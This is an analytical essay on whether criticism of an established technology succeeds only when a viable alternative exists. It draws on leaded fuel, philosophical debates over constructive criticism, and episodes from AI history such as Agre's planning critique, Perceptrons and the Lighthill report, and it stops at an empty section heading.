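# When Criticism of a Technology Leads to Its Change: The Role of Alternatives

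## What counts as criticism, change and a viable alternative

Some technologies go out of use after years of public criticism, while others remain. Leaded fuel is no longer used in cars anywhere, but small piston-engined aircraft still use it. Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to car and aeroplane fuel in the early 1920s to raise its octane rating and prevent engine knock. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and its service stations stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). In the United States, aviation gasoline is now the only transport fuel that contains lead. Use of the leaded fuel there is to stop by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026).

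Critics object to the same additive in both cases for the same reason: lead harms the people who take it in, especially children. The most visible difference is that drivers had another suitable fuel, while owners of high-performance aircraft have had no agreed equivalent. The cases also differ in the number of people exposed and the consequences of an engine failing in the air, among other things, so the contrast alone proves nothing. It does suggest a lesson that many people draw, that critics of a technology get nowhere until somebody has something better. That lesson combines several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

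### Two claims about alternatives

In this report, criticism means a public, reasoned claim that a technology does harm or fails, made in order to change it. A residents' group that publishes blood-lead measurements and asks the airport to stop selling leaded fuel meets this definition, unlike a resident who grumbles about aircraft exhaust. The criticism must target an established technology, meaning one that is already in wide use and has users, suppliers and rules that depend on it.

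Jason Crawford (2020), who writes the blog *The Roots of Progress*, holds that anyone who wants to criticise a technology should show that a viable alternative exists. This is a claim about what critics should do. A separate claim is that criticism succeeds only where an alternative exists. Neither claim implies the other. A critic who offers no alternative can still succeed because an engineer elsewhere has developed one, and offering a careful design does not guarantee success.

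The sociologist Erik Olin Wright drew a related distinction about capitalism that also applies to technology. In *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, Wright (2012) separated the claim that existing institutions cause much human suffering from the claim that transforming them in the right way would reduce it. The second does not follow from the first, since the transformation could cause more suffering than it prevents. Wright understood the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that the unintended harms of deliberate social change generally exceed its unintended benefits, and that they grow with the size of the change. Wright rejected Hayek's pessimism but thought history supported the argument too well for it to be dismissed. Similarly, a researcher can prove that a pesticide kills birds without considering what farmers might use instead, but recommending a ban requires some view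 of what farmers would do next.

The claim about what works has three versions, and they need different evidence.

- **Necessary.** Criticism never changes an established technology unless a viable alternative exists. One clear counterexample is enough to refute this.
- **Sufficient.** Wherever a viable alternative exists, criticism succeeds. Again one counterexample will do.
- **Helpful.** A viable alternative makes success likelier, quicker or more complete. No single case can settle this, because it is a claim about how often things happen, and testing it takes a comparison of cases with and without alternatives.

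The sufficient version of the claim already looks doubtful. Walsh (2026) reported in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, for the aviation news site AVweb, that San Diego's Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also offering an unleaded one. This is evidence that putting an alternative on sale is not enough, but it is weaker evidence against the full claim, because the unleaded fuel may not have been viable for every aircraft that refueled there.

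### Kinds of change and kinds of alternative

"Success" also needs breaking up, because critics can win things of very different size. Four outcomes cover most cases:

- **Repair** alters a technology to reduce the harm while keeping it in use, as when a factory fits a filter to its chimney.
- **Restriction** leaves the technology as it is but limits who may use it, where, or how much. Moving coal fires away from houses, one of the steps that Crawford lists in the long effort to clean up city air, belongs here.
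- **Withdrawal** is a decision by an owner, user or authority to stop using a technology in some setting.
- **Abolition** is the general and lasting end of a technology, or of a whole class of its uses.

A series of withdrawals can add up to abolition. According to UNEP, 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Each country that stopped made a withdrawal, and when Algeria, the last country to stop, did so, the use of leaded petrol on roads was abolished. The outcomes also differ in the alternatives they require. Repair requires only a modification to the existing technology, whereas abolition requires every user to switch or give something up, including those whose engines are hardest to adapt. The claim that criticism fails without an alternative may therefore be true of abolition but not of repair.

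An alternative is any other way to meet the need that a technology serves. A **substitute** does the same job for the same users and requires little change from them. For example, a driver who switches to unleaded petrol fills the same tank at the same kind of pump. A **fallback** is the earlier practice to which users can return. Crawford observes that the best alternative to a new technology is typically the thing it replaced, which for cars was horses. **Doing without** means leaving the need unmet, or meeting less of it.

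An older technology remains a viable alternative for a limited time, though how long varies a good deal. Handloom weavers could not compete with the power loom, so handloom weaving disappeared as a practical option even for people who preferred it. Animal power lasted much longer on American farms. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008), a historical survey of technology in use, includes a photograph of a farmer in Washington State driving twenty mules in front of a combine harvester in 1941, when tractors had been displacing horses and mules in some areas for twenty-five years. Edgerton argues that alternatives exist for nearly all technologies, and that historians too often write as if none could.

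If he is right, "there is no alternative" is almost never literally true. Doing without the technology is also always an option. People who use the phrase generally mean that no substitute or fallback is good enough, so the dispute is about what counts as "viable".

### Three tests for an alternative

In an earlier essay, *Compass Points*, Wright (2006) proposed three tests for alternatives to existing institutions. An alternative is *desirable* if it would be better in principle, whether or not anyone could make it work. It is *viable* if, once in place, it would keep producing the benefits that motivated it. It is *achievable* if people can get there from here, given who supports and opposes the change and how conditions are moving. The tests are nested, so some desirable alternatives are not viable and some viable ones are not achievable. Wright's example of an alternative that was not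 viable is central planning, which socialists wanted for good reasons but which defeated its own aims once in operation.

An alternative to a technology is viable if it works well enough, at an acceptable cost and at the scale needed. Viability always depends on the use and the date. Wright made the same point about social policy: an unconditional basic income might be viable in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of mutual obligation but fail in one without them. In aviation, lower-octane unleaded fuels suit most low-performance engines but cannot be used in high-performance ones.

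Two parties can therefore disagree about whether the same product is a viable alternative. In *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), the environmental law organisation Earthjustice and its co-signatories told the FAA that approved unleaded fuels exist for nearly all piston aircraft. Four months later, the FAA still listed as open questions what switching would cost aircraft owners and whether the new fuels can safely mix. Approval means that an aircraft may use a fuel, but viability also depends on cost and supply, and a critic who treats approval as sufficient will seem to aircraft owners to have ignored the harder problems.

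Wright added that social limits, unlike the speed of light, depend partly on what people believe about them. If nobody thinks an alternative can work, nobody prepares for it, and it stays out of reach. Technologies face both kinds of limit. No campaign can change the octane an engine needs, but prices, production volumes and official standards are more like Wright's social limits, because they respond to what investors and regulators expect. When critics are told that an alternative is "not viable", it is therefore useful to ask whether the obstacle is chemistry or only the current state of investment.

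### When change pays: an illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how alternatives enter the case for change. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a method that any regulator uses. Let H be the harm a technology does and V its value to users. The subscript 0 marks the present technology and 1 the next best option, and K is the switching cost, the one-off cost of moving from one to the other. Keeping the present technology is worth V0 − H0. Moving is worth V1 − H1 − K. Change pays when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

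**H0 − H1 > (V0 − V1) + K**

The left side is the harm removed, and the right side is the value lost plus the cost of switching, K. Harm and value recur every year but K is incurred only once, so all three must be measured over the same period. Suppose H0 = 50 and K = 5 throughout. If the only option is to do without the technology, V1 and H1 are both zero.

| Case | V0 | V1 | H1 | Harm removed | Value lost plus K | Does change pay? |
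|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable technology, no alternative | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 105 | No |
| Valuable technology, good substitute | 100 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 15 | Yes |
| Less valuable technology, no alternative | 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 35 | Yes |

The substitute makes it worthwhile to change the valuable technology, even though it is somewhat worse for users and still does some harm. It could be much worse and still justify the change, since with H1 at 10, V1 only has to exceed 65. In the last row, the only alternative is doing without, but change is still worthwhile because the technology's harm outweighs its value. In principle, then, change can be justified without a substitute, though whether it actually happens in such cases is a historical question.

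The term V0 − V1 has a precedent in economic history. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Robert Fogel (1962) set out to measure what railroads had added to the American economy. He opens with the idea that an event's significance appears only by contrast with what might have happened instead, which for the railroads meant using canals and rivers. He developed a measure called social savings, which Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it did after an innovation if it didn't have that innovation. If a million people get something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

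Social saving overstates the gain from an innovation because it assumes that people would otherwise buy the same quantity at the old, higher price. In fact they would buy less and drop the uses they valued least. Leunig calculates the size of the error by comparing social saving with consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain. If a one per cent rise in price cuts sales by about one per cent, the true gain is 69% of the social saving when the innovation halved the price, and 26% when it cut the price to a tenth. Anyone who defends a technology by assuming that today's level of use must continue in full makes the same mistake, and the error is largest for technologies that made something much cheaper.

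V0 − V1 can stay in dispute even when the records are good. Fogel concluded that the railroads' contribution was modest. Nearly forty years later, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reworked the problem and found that the contribution may have been much greater, according to the bank's *Railroad Redux* (2001).

The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses. In the middle row of the table, society gains 25 overall, but users lose 15 if they pay for the switch, and the benefit goes to the people who were being harmed. Leaded aviation fuel is roughly such a case. Its users fly aircraft that typically carry two to ten people, while EPA (2023), the US environmental regulator, warned of risks to nearby communities. Such users have no reason to switch, however good the substitute, unless someone pays or orders them to.

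The rule also leaves out who decides, which matters because a change can easily satisfy the rule's arithmetic and then wait years for someone with the authority to make it. When the EPA determined that lead from aircraft endangers public health, the finding did not restrict the fuel. It required the EPA to propose emission standards for engines and a different agency, the FAA, to write the standards for fuel.

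Finally, the rule assumes that H is known, but the dispute is usually about H. Critics might put the harm at 50 and the manufacturer at 10. Much successful criticism probably works by changing what officials and the public believe about H0, while the other terms stay the same. An alternative doesn't settle that dispute, but it lowers the amount of harm that critics have to prove.

### Why case histories mislead

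Most of the evidence on these questions comes from case histories, and the cases people remember are a poor sample. Campaigns that ended a technology are commemorated and publicized, so people remember them better than failed campaigns, which leave little record. Edgerton similarly criticizes histories of invention for following the early years of technologies that later became important and neglecting most inventions, which nobody ever used. He proposes studying all the inventions of a given time, regardless of how they turned out.

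The same remedy applies to criticism. Suppose that nine out of ten famous successes had a good substitute available. This is little evidence for the claim that substitutes help until someone counts the failures. If nine out of ten failed campaigns also had one, the substitute made no visible difference.

Hindsight adds a second distortion by making a successful substitute look inevitable and criticism of the old technology look unnecessary. Leaded petrol is a counterexample. Most high-income countries had prohibited it by the 1980s, so a working replacement existed, yet almost all low- and middle-income countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002. Ending its use took another nineteen years of technical help, refinery investment and argument with local oil dealers and lead producers, according to UNEP, which led the campaign and so has an interest in believing it mattered. Even so, the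 long gap between the first and last bans suggests that the substitute did not spread on its merits alone.

The claim that events could have gone otherwise needs support. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, an essay published by Technology's Stories, treats it as a claim about possible worlds that obey the same regularities as this one but in which chance and human choices lead to different outcomes. For any particular technology, the practical test is what critics, users and regulators could have known about the alternatives when the criticism was made, and whether anyone could have bought one then.

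## Whether critics must supply an alternative

Crawford's claim that critics should show a viable alternative concerns what critics ought to do, so no count of successful and failed campaigns can settle it. It rests on an argument, which Crawford makes in a short essay about the mixed effects of technical progress. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most technologies improve life in some respects and worsen it in others.
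2. A fair judgement therefore weighs the total effect, including the long-term effect once people have adapted to the technology and reduced its harms.
3. A fair judge then compares that total with the alternatives.
4. An alternative may exist and still be no use in a particular situation.
5. So anyone who criticises a technology should show a viable alternative. It should keep important properties such as cost, speed, productivity, scalability and reliability, or make up elsewhere for what it loses.

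Crawford's main example is chemotherapy. Nausea is a real side effect and may lead a patient to choose another treatment, but it does not show that chemotherapy is a bad technique. He applies the same reasoning to the claim that farmers need pesticides only because they plant a single crop over large areas. One could equally say that patients need anti-nausea pills only because they are having chemotherapy. Neither remark shows that the practice is a bad one, which for single-crop farming would require explaining what problem it solves and what else would solve it.

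The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they don't fully support the fifth. If judging a technology as a whole requires a comparison, then a person who condemns the whole technology must supply one. It doesn't follow that a person who reports a harm must do so too. Crawford writes that people can and should identify the drawbacks of pesticides, coal and factories, so he may be using "criticize" to mean "condemn", but his closing demand isn't limited to people who condemn a technology.

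One of his own examples shows why the limit matters. In the 1800s, death rates were distinctly higher in cities than in the countryside until cities built better water and sewage systems towards the end of the century. A statistician who published those rates in 1850 would have had no viable alternative to city life to propose, and might not have known how to build a sewer, but the figures would still have been a good reason to find out what was killing people.

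### A milder demand

In *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents*, the journalism researcher Sara Watson asks less of critics than Crawford does. She lists "deconstruction without alternatives" among the traps for technology writers. Her chief example is Evgeny Morozov, who attacks "solutionism", the belief that every problem has a solution, often a technological one. Watson thinks this position conveniently excuses Morozov from proposing solutions of his own, though he regards his refusal to do so as useful in its own way.

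The alternatives Watson wants can be small. In a companion guide, the Tow Center's *Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism*, she accepts a policy recommendation, a design fix or even a thought experiment. For instance, she suggests that critics ask Uber to show passengers their own scores, a change critics can propose without knowing how to run a taxi firm.

Watson's other reason for wanting alternatives is that she expects readers who have seen another possibility to begin demanding it, which would force companies to consider their options. She bases this prediction on interviews with journalists and editors and on writing she admires, and she does not compare the results of criticism with and without alternatives. She also concedes that finding the alternative is the hardest part, especially for a journalist, because a writer with a good idea for a better service would do better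 to found a company than to write about the idea for little pay.

Some of the people Watson interviewed don't think every critic needs to offer an alternative. Sarah Leonard, an editor at *The Nation*, told her that some people are born critics who will never come up with answers, and that this is fine if their critiques are sharp. The journalist Alexis Madrigal said that change takes radicals, company insiders who are slightly more ethical than their colleagues, and reporters who dig up facts without caring about ideology. If Madrigal is right, critics may collectively need an alternative without any one of them having a duty to supply it.

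### What "constructive" adds

In *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) asks what people want when they ask for constructive criticism. For Geuss, a critic in the full sense analyses something, judges it, and cites its features as reasons for the judgement. A constructive critic must also meet one of two conditions. The weaker is to say concretely what else in the world would have to change for the thing to escape the criticism. The stronger is to tell the people responsible what steps they should take.

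Geuss imagines that an unqualified surgeon has killed his aunt in a routine operation. His objection to this would be sound even if he didn't know what physical condition would have kept her alive and couldn't tell the surgeon how to operate.

The example also offers some support for constructive criticism. Geuss can tell the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, to stop unqualified people from operating. A complaint that is unconstructive when he sends it to the surgeon is therefore constructive when he sends it to the Council. Similarly, residents near an airport can't tell a refiner how to make a high-octane unleaded fuel, but they can tell the airport to stop selling leaded fuel.

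In Geuss's other, harder case, a critic tells the directors of British Petroleum that their company wastes scarce resources and pollutes. The directors might answer that changing course would bankrupt the company, and that Shell would take its place and do the same things. Perhaps the only real remedy is that companies like BP should not exist, which the directors would hardly call constructive. Geuss concludes that whether criticism counts as constructive depends on what one can realistically expect of particular people. Those who demand constructive criticism often shift the burden of proof, because the critic then has to accept their view of what is reasonable.

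Crawford's list of important properties raises the same problem. Technologies usually become established by doing well on cost, speed and scale, so a test on those terms favours them. Crawford describes how weavers once worked at home on their own looms and kept their own hours, until the far more productive factory system took that independence away, mostly for good. A weaver who objected could not name another way to make cloth as fast, but the loss was still real. Crawford allows gains on one dimension to offset losses on another, so his standard could in principle count independence. But the weaver and the factory owner would first have to agree on what independence was worth, and an alternative design would not help them agree.

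Geuss also warns that when people compare a thing with its substitute, they tend to consider one narrow use and ignore everything around it. Chopsticks can replace a fork for rice but not a spoon for soup, and they work only for someone who has learned to use them. Motor vehicles could replace horses only once people had learned to drive. The more a proposed change affects beyond the narrow use, the harder it is to agree that the replacement is better overall.

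Geuss does not think that critics can ignore replacement altogether, since people need some way of getting food even after a revolution. He calls it generally laudable to remind people of the question "what is to be done?", but he says that nobody can decide in advance whether a case calls for constructive or negative criticism. He has a personal stake in the matter because people have often charged him with offering no constructive alternative, as a review of his book *A World Without Why* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions.

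### Refusing the demand

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno took a stronger position. Geuss reports that Adorno thought modern societies could absorb almost any criticism, however severe, and that philosophy therefore had to remain relentlessly negative. In his 1969 essay "Critique", Adorno complained that people who tolerate only constructive criticism have tamed it in advance. He also suggested that a precise account of what is false already points towards something better.

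That suggestion fits some technologies well. Evidence that lead in petrol harms children points towards removing it. But that is only a direction, and a refiner would still have to find another way to raise the octane rating and check that it was safe. Geuss reads Adorno's call for pure negativity as a deliberate exaggeration, meant to draw attention to assumptions about what people can reasonably expect of one another.

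The philosopher Michel Foucault answers the demand that critics supply an alternative in "Questions of Method", an interview in *Power* based on a discussion with historians in May 1978. An interviewer told him that social workers in prisons had found *Discipline and Punish*, his history of imprisonment, anaesthetising because its logic seemed so complete that it left them no room to act. Foucault replied that he wanted such people to "no longer know what to do", so that routines they had taken for granted would become difficult. He said that people who don't know which way to turn are at least looking, and so are not anaesthetised.

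He also rejected the idea that critics must have a reform to offer, and said nobody should listen to people who say "Don't criticize, since you're not capable of carrying out a reform". He wanted those with a stake in the prisons, above all the prisoners, to work out what to do through conflict, experiment and discussion. He thought a plan drawn up in advance by an expert would only get in their way.

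This is partly a claim about how institutions change, and Foucault offered little evidence for it in the interview. The introduction to *Power* supplies some. It recalls that the Socialist government elected in France in 1981 abolished the death penalty and reformed penal justice, and it describes Foucault as one of the voices that had most effectively stirred left-wing politicians on these subjects. But the introduction was written by admirers, and the death penalty is an easy case in one respect, because courts could still send people to prison, an alternative Foucault did not have to invent.

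His argument is also stronger for prisons than for machines and chemicals. Prisoners and guards know things about a prison that outside planners don't, and their conflicts may bring that knowledge out. Farmers and pesticide makers may argue for years without discovering another way to kill an insect, because finding one requires chemical research.

### Who should look for the remedy

The critic of a technology is rarely the person who develops its replacement, because finding a harm and designing a remedy take different skills. An epidemiologist who links a degreasing solvent to a disease knows how to compare groups of workers, but has no special knowledge of what could replace the solvent. A rule that only people with a replacement may criticise would exclude many of the people best able to detect harm.

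Finding an alternative takes resources as much as skill. People who breathe a factory's smoke seldom have a laboratory, while the manufacturer has engineers, test data and knowledge of its own process. Requiring critics to produce the alternative therefore leaves the search to the side least equipped for it. The manufacturer could search most cheaply, but it has little reason to start as long as the lack of an alternative protects its product.

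A defender of Crawford could answer that complaints are easy to make. Every technology has drawbacks, and an authority that acted on every complaint would soon do more harm than good. This worry is fair, but critics can address it with evidence of how large the harm is and what causes it. An authority can use that evidence to rank complaints, including those that come without a remedy.

The comparison Crawford asks for can also include doing without the technology, as the accounting rule described earlier does. Crawford asks what people gained from a technology, and a critic who recommends doing without it has to answer that question in full, because people would lose all of those gains.

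### What survives of Crawford's argument

What a critic owes therefore depends on what the critic asserts. The table sorts the common assertions.

| What the critic asserts | What the critic has to show | Is an alternative needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The technology causes a certain harm | Evidence of the harm and its cause | No |
| The harm is avoidable | Some change that would avoid it | Yes, at least in outline |
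| The technology does more harm than good | Its total effects | Only doing without |
| Users should move to a named product | That the product is viable for those users | Yes |
| An authority should ban the technology by a certain date | What users will do after that date | Yes, though a fallback or doing without may be enough |

Crawford's demand fits the last two rows well. His warning against arguing from a single drawback also applies to anyone who says a technology does more harm than good. But his demand does not work for someone who reports a harm, and most criticism starts with such a report.

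Whoever makes the decision is mainly responsible for comparing a technology with its alternatives. A regulator cannot responsibly ban an aviation fuel without asking what aircraft will burn instead, even if the residents who complained never raised the question. Critics who help with the comparison make the regulator's job easier and may improve their own chances of success, but their evidence is no weaker if they leave the comparison to the regulator.

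### Scientific theories and their rivals

Philosophers of science have made a claim about theories that resembles Crawford's about technologies. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists give up a paradigm, the shared framework that guides research in their field, only when another is ready to replace it, and that conflicting observations alone are not enough. Imre Lakatos turned this into a rule in 1970, holding that no theory counts as falsified until a better one has appeared.

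Scientists have good reason to keep a faulty theory until they have a better one. Every important theory faces some results that it cannot explain, so scientists who dropped a theory at the first conflict would have none left. They can still use a theory with known faults to decide which experiments to run. Likewise, a faulty technology still does a job, and people who gave up every faulty technology would have very few.

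The parallel with scientific theories fails because delay in replacing a technology can harm people who had no say in the decision. A town that keeps lead in its petrol for another twenty years exposes its children to the lead, whereas astronomers who keep a flawed theory of planetary motion for that long lose only time. Kuhn and Lakatos had no need to consider this kind of harm.

Doing without a technology is also a more serious option than doing without a theory. A physicist with no theory has little idea what to measure next, but a farmer can give up one pesticide and still farm. Authorities can withdraw a technology from one place or use while leaving it in others.

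Kuhn was describing when scientists abandon a framework, and his account leaves them free to criticise it before then. Scientists routinely publish criticisms of a rival's method or data without offering a new theory. Engineers, however, make claims about what works, so they tend to regard a better product as the only convincing criticism. Artificial intelligence is both a science and a branch of engineering, so it is a useful case for seeing what happens when people inside a field must prove their objections by building something.

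### "Write a better program"

Philip Agre earned a doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988, worked in its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and later became a social scientist. His memoir of trying to reform artificial intelligence (Agre, 1997) describes what happened when he told colleagues that their basic picture of intelligence was wrong.

That picture relied on planning. A planning program builds a symbolic list of actions that will reach a goal and then carries them out, and AI researchers of the time commonly assumed that people do much the same. Agre came to doubt this by recording what he did at home for a couple of years, using a method he developed with his fellow student David Chapman. In one episode, he was washing dishes while the silverware kept slipping into the garbage disposal. He concluded that most activity is routine interaction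 with a familiar world, and that solving problems in the head was the wrong place to start.

Agre's colleagues answered that if his idea was so good, he would use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's, and then everybody would believe him. This is Crawford's demand applied to laboratory work. Agre writes that he knew at the time the demand was wrong but could not say why, though by 1997 he had three reasons.

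One argument against requiring critics to supply an alternative is that any field needs room to reflect on its own methods. If every paper had to end with a new working system, many valuable criticisms would never appear, including some that would have led to better systems later. Reflection also lets researchers discuss the ethics of their work and learn from other fields.

Another reason critics of AI were expected to supply an alternative is that the field mixes science and engineering. AI researchers made scientific claims about knowledge, learning and language, which anyone may test against evidence, but they could defend these claims by engineering standards. When a critic said that a program misrepresented human learning, researchers often treated the objection as irrelevant because the program worked. Agre often encountered an explicit rule against criticising other people's work.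 The only argument the rule allowed was that one's own system did better on a given problem.

Agre's remaining reason concerns vocabulary. AI researchers used "planning" both as a technical term for a specific family of algorithms and as a word for any orderly behaviour. When Agre denied that people live by plans in the technical sense, colleagues thought he was denying that behaviour had any order. And if he built a program that worked without a plan, somebody could always describe it as having one and conclude that it was nothing new. The demand for a working alternative therefore required him to state his disagreement in the terms he was disputing.

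All this comes from one man's memory of disputes he largely lost, and his colleagues might tell it differently. The second reason does not depend on his memory, though. If a researcher claims that a program explains human learning, a psychologist does not need a program to show that people learn differently.

### Why Agre's own alternative fell short

Agre did try to meet the demand, and he drew from the attempt four reasons why alternatives are hard to build:

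- **Researchers cannot easily see all their own assumptions.** As a graduate student Agre looked for an original approach to how machines learn concepts. He kept arriving at a known one, in which all possible definitions of a concept form a mathematical structure called a lattice. It seemed inescapable to him, and only years later did he see that it followed from the ideas he had started with.
- **An intuition is not yet a technique.** Even after he had a different picture of everyday activity, he needed a new kind of program, or a new way of building programs, to express it.
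- **Colleagues may classify a new technique as an old one.** The elastic use of words such as "plan" made this easy.
- **One new method is not enough.** A useful system needs several methods that work together. An inventor who has only one must borrow the rest from existing practice, and they may pull the new method back towards the old assumptions.

The last obstacle is familiar outside computing. For example, a new fuel needs pumps, engines and approvals that suit it. Anyone who now proposes a safer design for advanced AI also faces this obstacle.

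Agre's first program, RA, worked in a "blocks world", a simulated table of toy blocks that AI researchers often used for experiments. RA improvised, reasoning afresh about its situation as quickly as it could, whereas a planner would have worked out a whole sequence of moves before making them. Chapman then wrote most of a second program, Pengi, which controlled a cartoon penguin in a video game. Pengi worked in a similar way but had a much more sophisticated model of vision than RA.

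Both programs turned out to contain an assumption their authors had meant to escape. They represented their worlds from above, as though from an infinite distance, as diagrams in AI papers usually did. In RA's world each block was labeled with its name, so the program never had to work out which object a symbol referred to. Pengi did not automatically have access to everything, but it had no body and therefore no real location, and any part of the screen might matter at any moment. It could keep referring to the same object only by following it across the screen, much as RA relied on names. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

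He did not consider either program a failure, because both introduced methods that might last. Masis (2014) argues in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that a viable alternative was never within Agre's reach. Agre had drawn on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of human existence as open and self-disclosing, which Masis thinks nobody can program without reducing it to a mechanism. On this view, Agre's lasting contribution was to make technical researchers examine their assumptions.

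Some change followed. Other researchers, including Rodney Brooks, were working along similar lines, and by 1997 the interactive style was one established approach among several. Researchers cited the 1987 paper on Pengi extensively. Agre notes that the American military had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots, which must cope with changing surroundings, and that his ideas happened to suit that aim. His partial alternative may therefore have gained attention more because it met a funder's needs than because of its merits.

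The episode supports Crawford in one respect. Agre found the bird's-eye view in his own thinking only after he and Chapman had built programs that contained it, and he still held in 1997 that nothing can replace the daily work of getting things to run. This is a good reason to urge critics to build, since they will learn where their own ideas are weak, but building should not be a condition for being heard.

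Agre proposed a different standard. A critic who thinks that a project rests on a mistake should work out what practical trouble the mistake ought to cause, then look for it in the project. Someone who doubts planning, for instance, might predict that planners will fail when the world changes faster than they can revise their plans. If the trouble appears, researchers have learned something, and if it doesn't, the critic has to explain why. Critics can meet this standard without a rival system, but they have to make a prediction that can fail.

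### AI's outside critics

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who helped set Agre on this path, criticized AI from the mid-1960s without proposing another way to build it. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that programmers could not capture these in explicit rules. Most AI researchers dismissed him. Agre sought him out while looking for people who could explain what was wrong with the field, and Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman led Agre to the philosophical and sociological works that informed his own criticism. Dreyfus's objections thus reached at least one laboratory even though he offered no alternative, but this took years and depended on a reader who could program.

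Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had far more immediate success with *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron is a simple learning machine that, in its most basic form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such machines cannot do certain simple tasks unless their parts become impractically large.

In the smallest example, the machine has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0, so the machine stays off only if *t* is at least 0. When one input is 1, the machine must switch on, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*. The machine therefore wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1, and no choice of weights can prevent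 this.

A second layer of units removes this limit, but researchers at the time had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected, but had not proved, that machines with more layers would be no more fruitful. Many people nonetheless took the book as proof that the whole approach, now called neural networks, had no future.

In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that this reading prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, had become established, with its own funding and authority. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and Minsky was one of its leaders. Agre's history is consistent with Olazaran's argument. Agre lists simulated neural networks among several ideas that researchers took seriously after the war, before a handful of mostly symbolic methods came to define the field.

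If Olazaran is right, the perceptron case supports the claim that criticism works better when an alternative exists, because symbolic AI made it easier for Minsky and Papert's readers to abandon neural networks. The case also shows that a criticism's success is poor evidence that it was right. Researchers revived neural networks in the 1980s with a practical method for training several layers. Neural networks later did better than symbolic AI, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

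The Lighthill report, by contrast, offered no other route to machine intelligence. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, commissioned this assessment of the field from the applied mathematician James Lighthill and published it in 1973. He found the results disappointing, especially in work meant to link automation with the study of the brain. One of his main reasons was combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. Ten choices at each of ten steps produce ten billion sequences. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones.

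Deep cuts in British funding for AI followed the Lighthill report. The report may not have caused all of them, since a council that orders such a review may already have doubts. Still, the sequence counts against the view that criticism achieves nothing without a rival method. Lighthill did not need to offer one, because the council was choosing between AI and other research and could spend the money elsewhere the following year. The cuts mostly hurt the researchers who lost their grants. AI in 1973 was also barely an established technology in the sense used here. Few people outside the laboratories depended on it, so almost nobody needed a replacement when the funding stopped.

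## How an available substitute helps criticism succeed

A known substitute may help the critics of a technology, as symbolic AI seems to have helped the critics of neural networks. People may be more willing to believe that a technology does harm if they find the remedy acceptable. Campaigners can ask for a specific substitute, and officials who want to act can adopt it. A firm that sells the substitute may also support the critics. There is some evidence for each of these effects, though much of it comes from outside technology.

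### Believing that there is a problem

People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) named this tendency and tested it in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In the best-known experiment, American Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and read about a policy for dealing with the warming. For some participants the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and for others it was a free-market approach, such as new green technology.

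IFLScience and other outlets reported that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave much the same answers whichever policy they read about. The crime study found the effect on the other side of politics, among supporters of gun control, who played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that people can find a remedy more immediately threatening than the problem it is meant to solve.

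If the effect carries over to technologies, a pilot who hears that the remedy for lead pollution is to close the airport will doubt the blood-lead figures more than one who hears about an unleaded fuel for the same engine. But the two climate policies in the experiment differed in their politics, and nobody told participants that one would work and the other wouldn't. The result therefore concerns remedies that people find acceptable, and these may not be viable. Everyone in that comparison also read about some remedy, so it cannot show whether people deny a problem more when they don't know of any remedy.

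The samples were also small. Duke Today reports that each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants from both parties, so each of the two percentages is probably based on a few dozen Republicans. Large projects that repeat published social science experiments have confirmed the findings of only about half the papers they tested, which is a reason to treat a gap of 33 percentage points with caution.

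The closest thing to a replication is *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), which comes partly from the same researchers. It reports four new experiments on issues that did not divide liberals from conservatives. Once the researchers paired an issue with a solution that suited one side, the two sides began to disagree about how serious the issue was. People who disliked the solution played the problem down, while people who liked it exaggerated the problem, a tendency called solution attraction. These results complicate the advice that critics should always name a remedy, because a remedy that wins over one group may put off another. A critic who wants both groups to accept the evidence might do better to present it alone.

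Surveys don't establish whether people doubt climate change because they oppose the policies meant to address it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, among Republicans as well as Democrats. They noted that opposition to the policies might reduce belief, as solution aversion implies, or that doubts about the climate might reduce support for the policies. Most kinds of messages also have very little effect on Americans' belief in climate change, and even less on their support for climate policies.

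### Defending what seems inescapable

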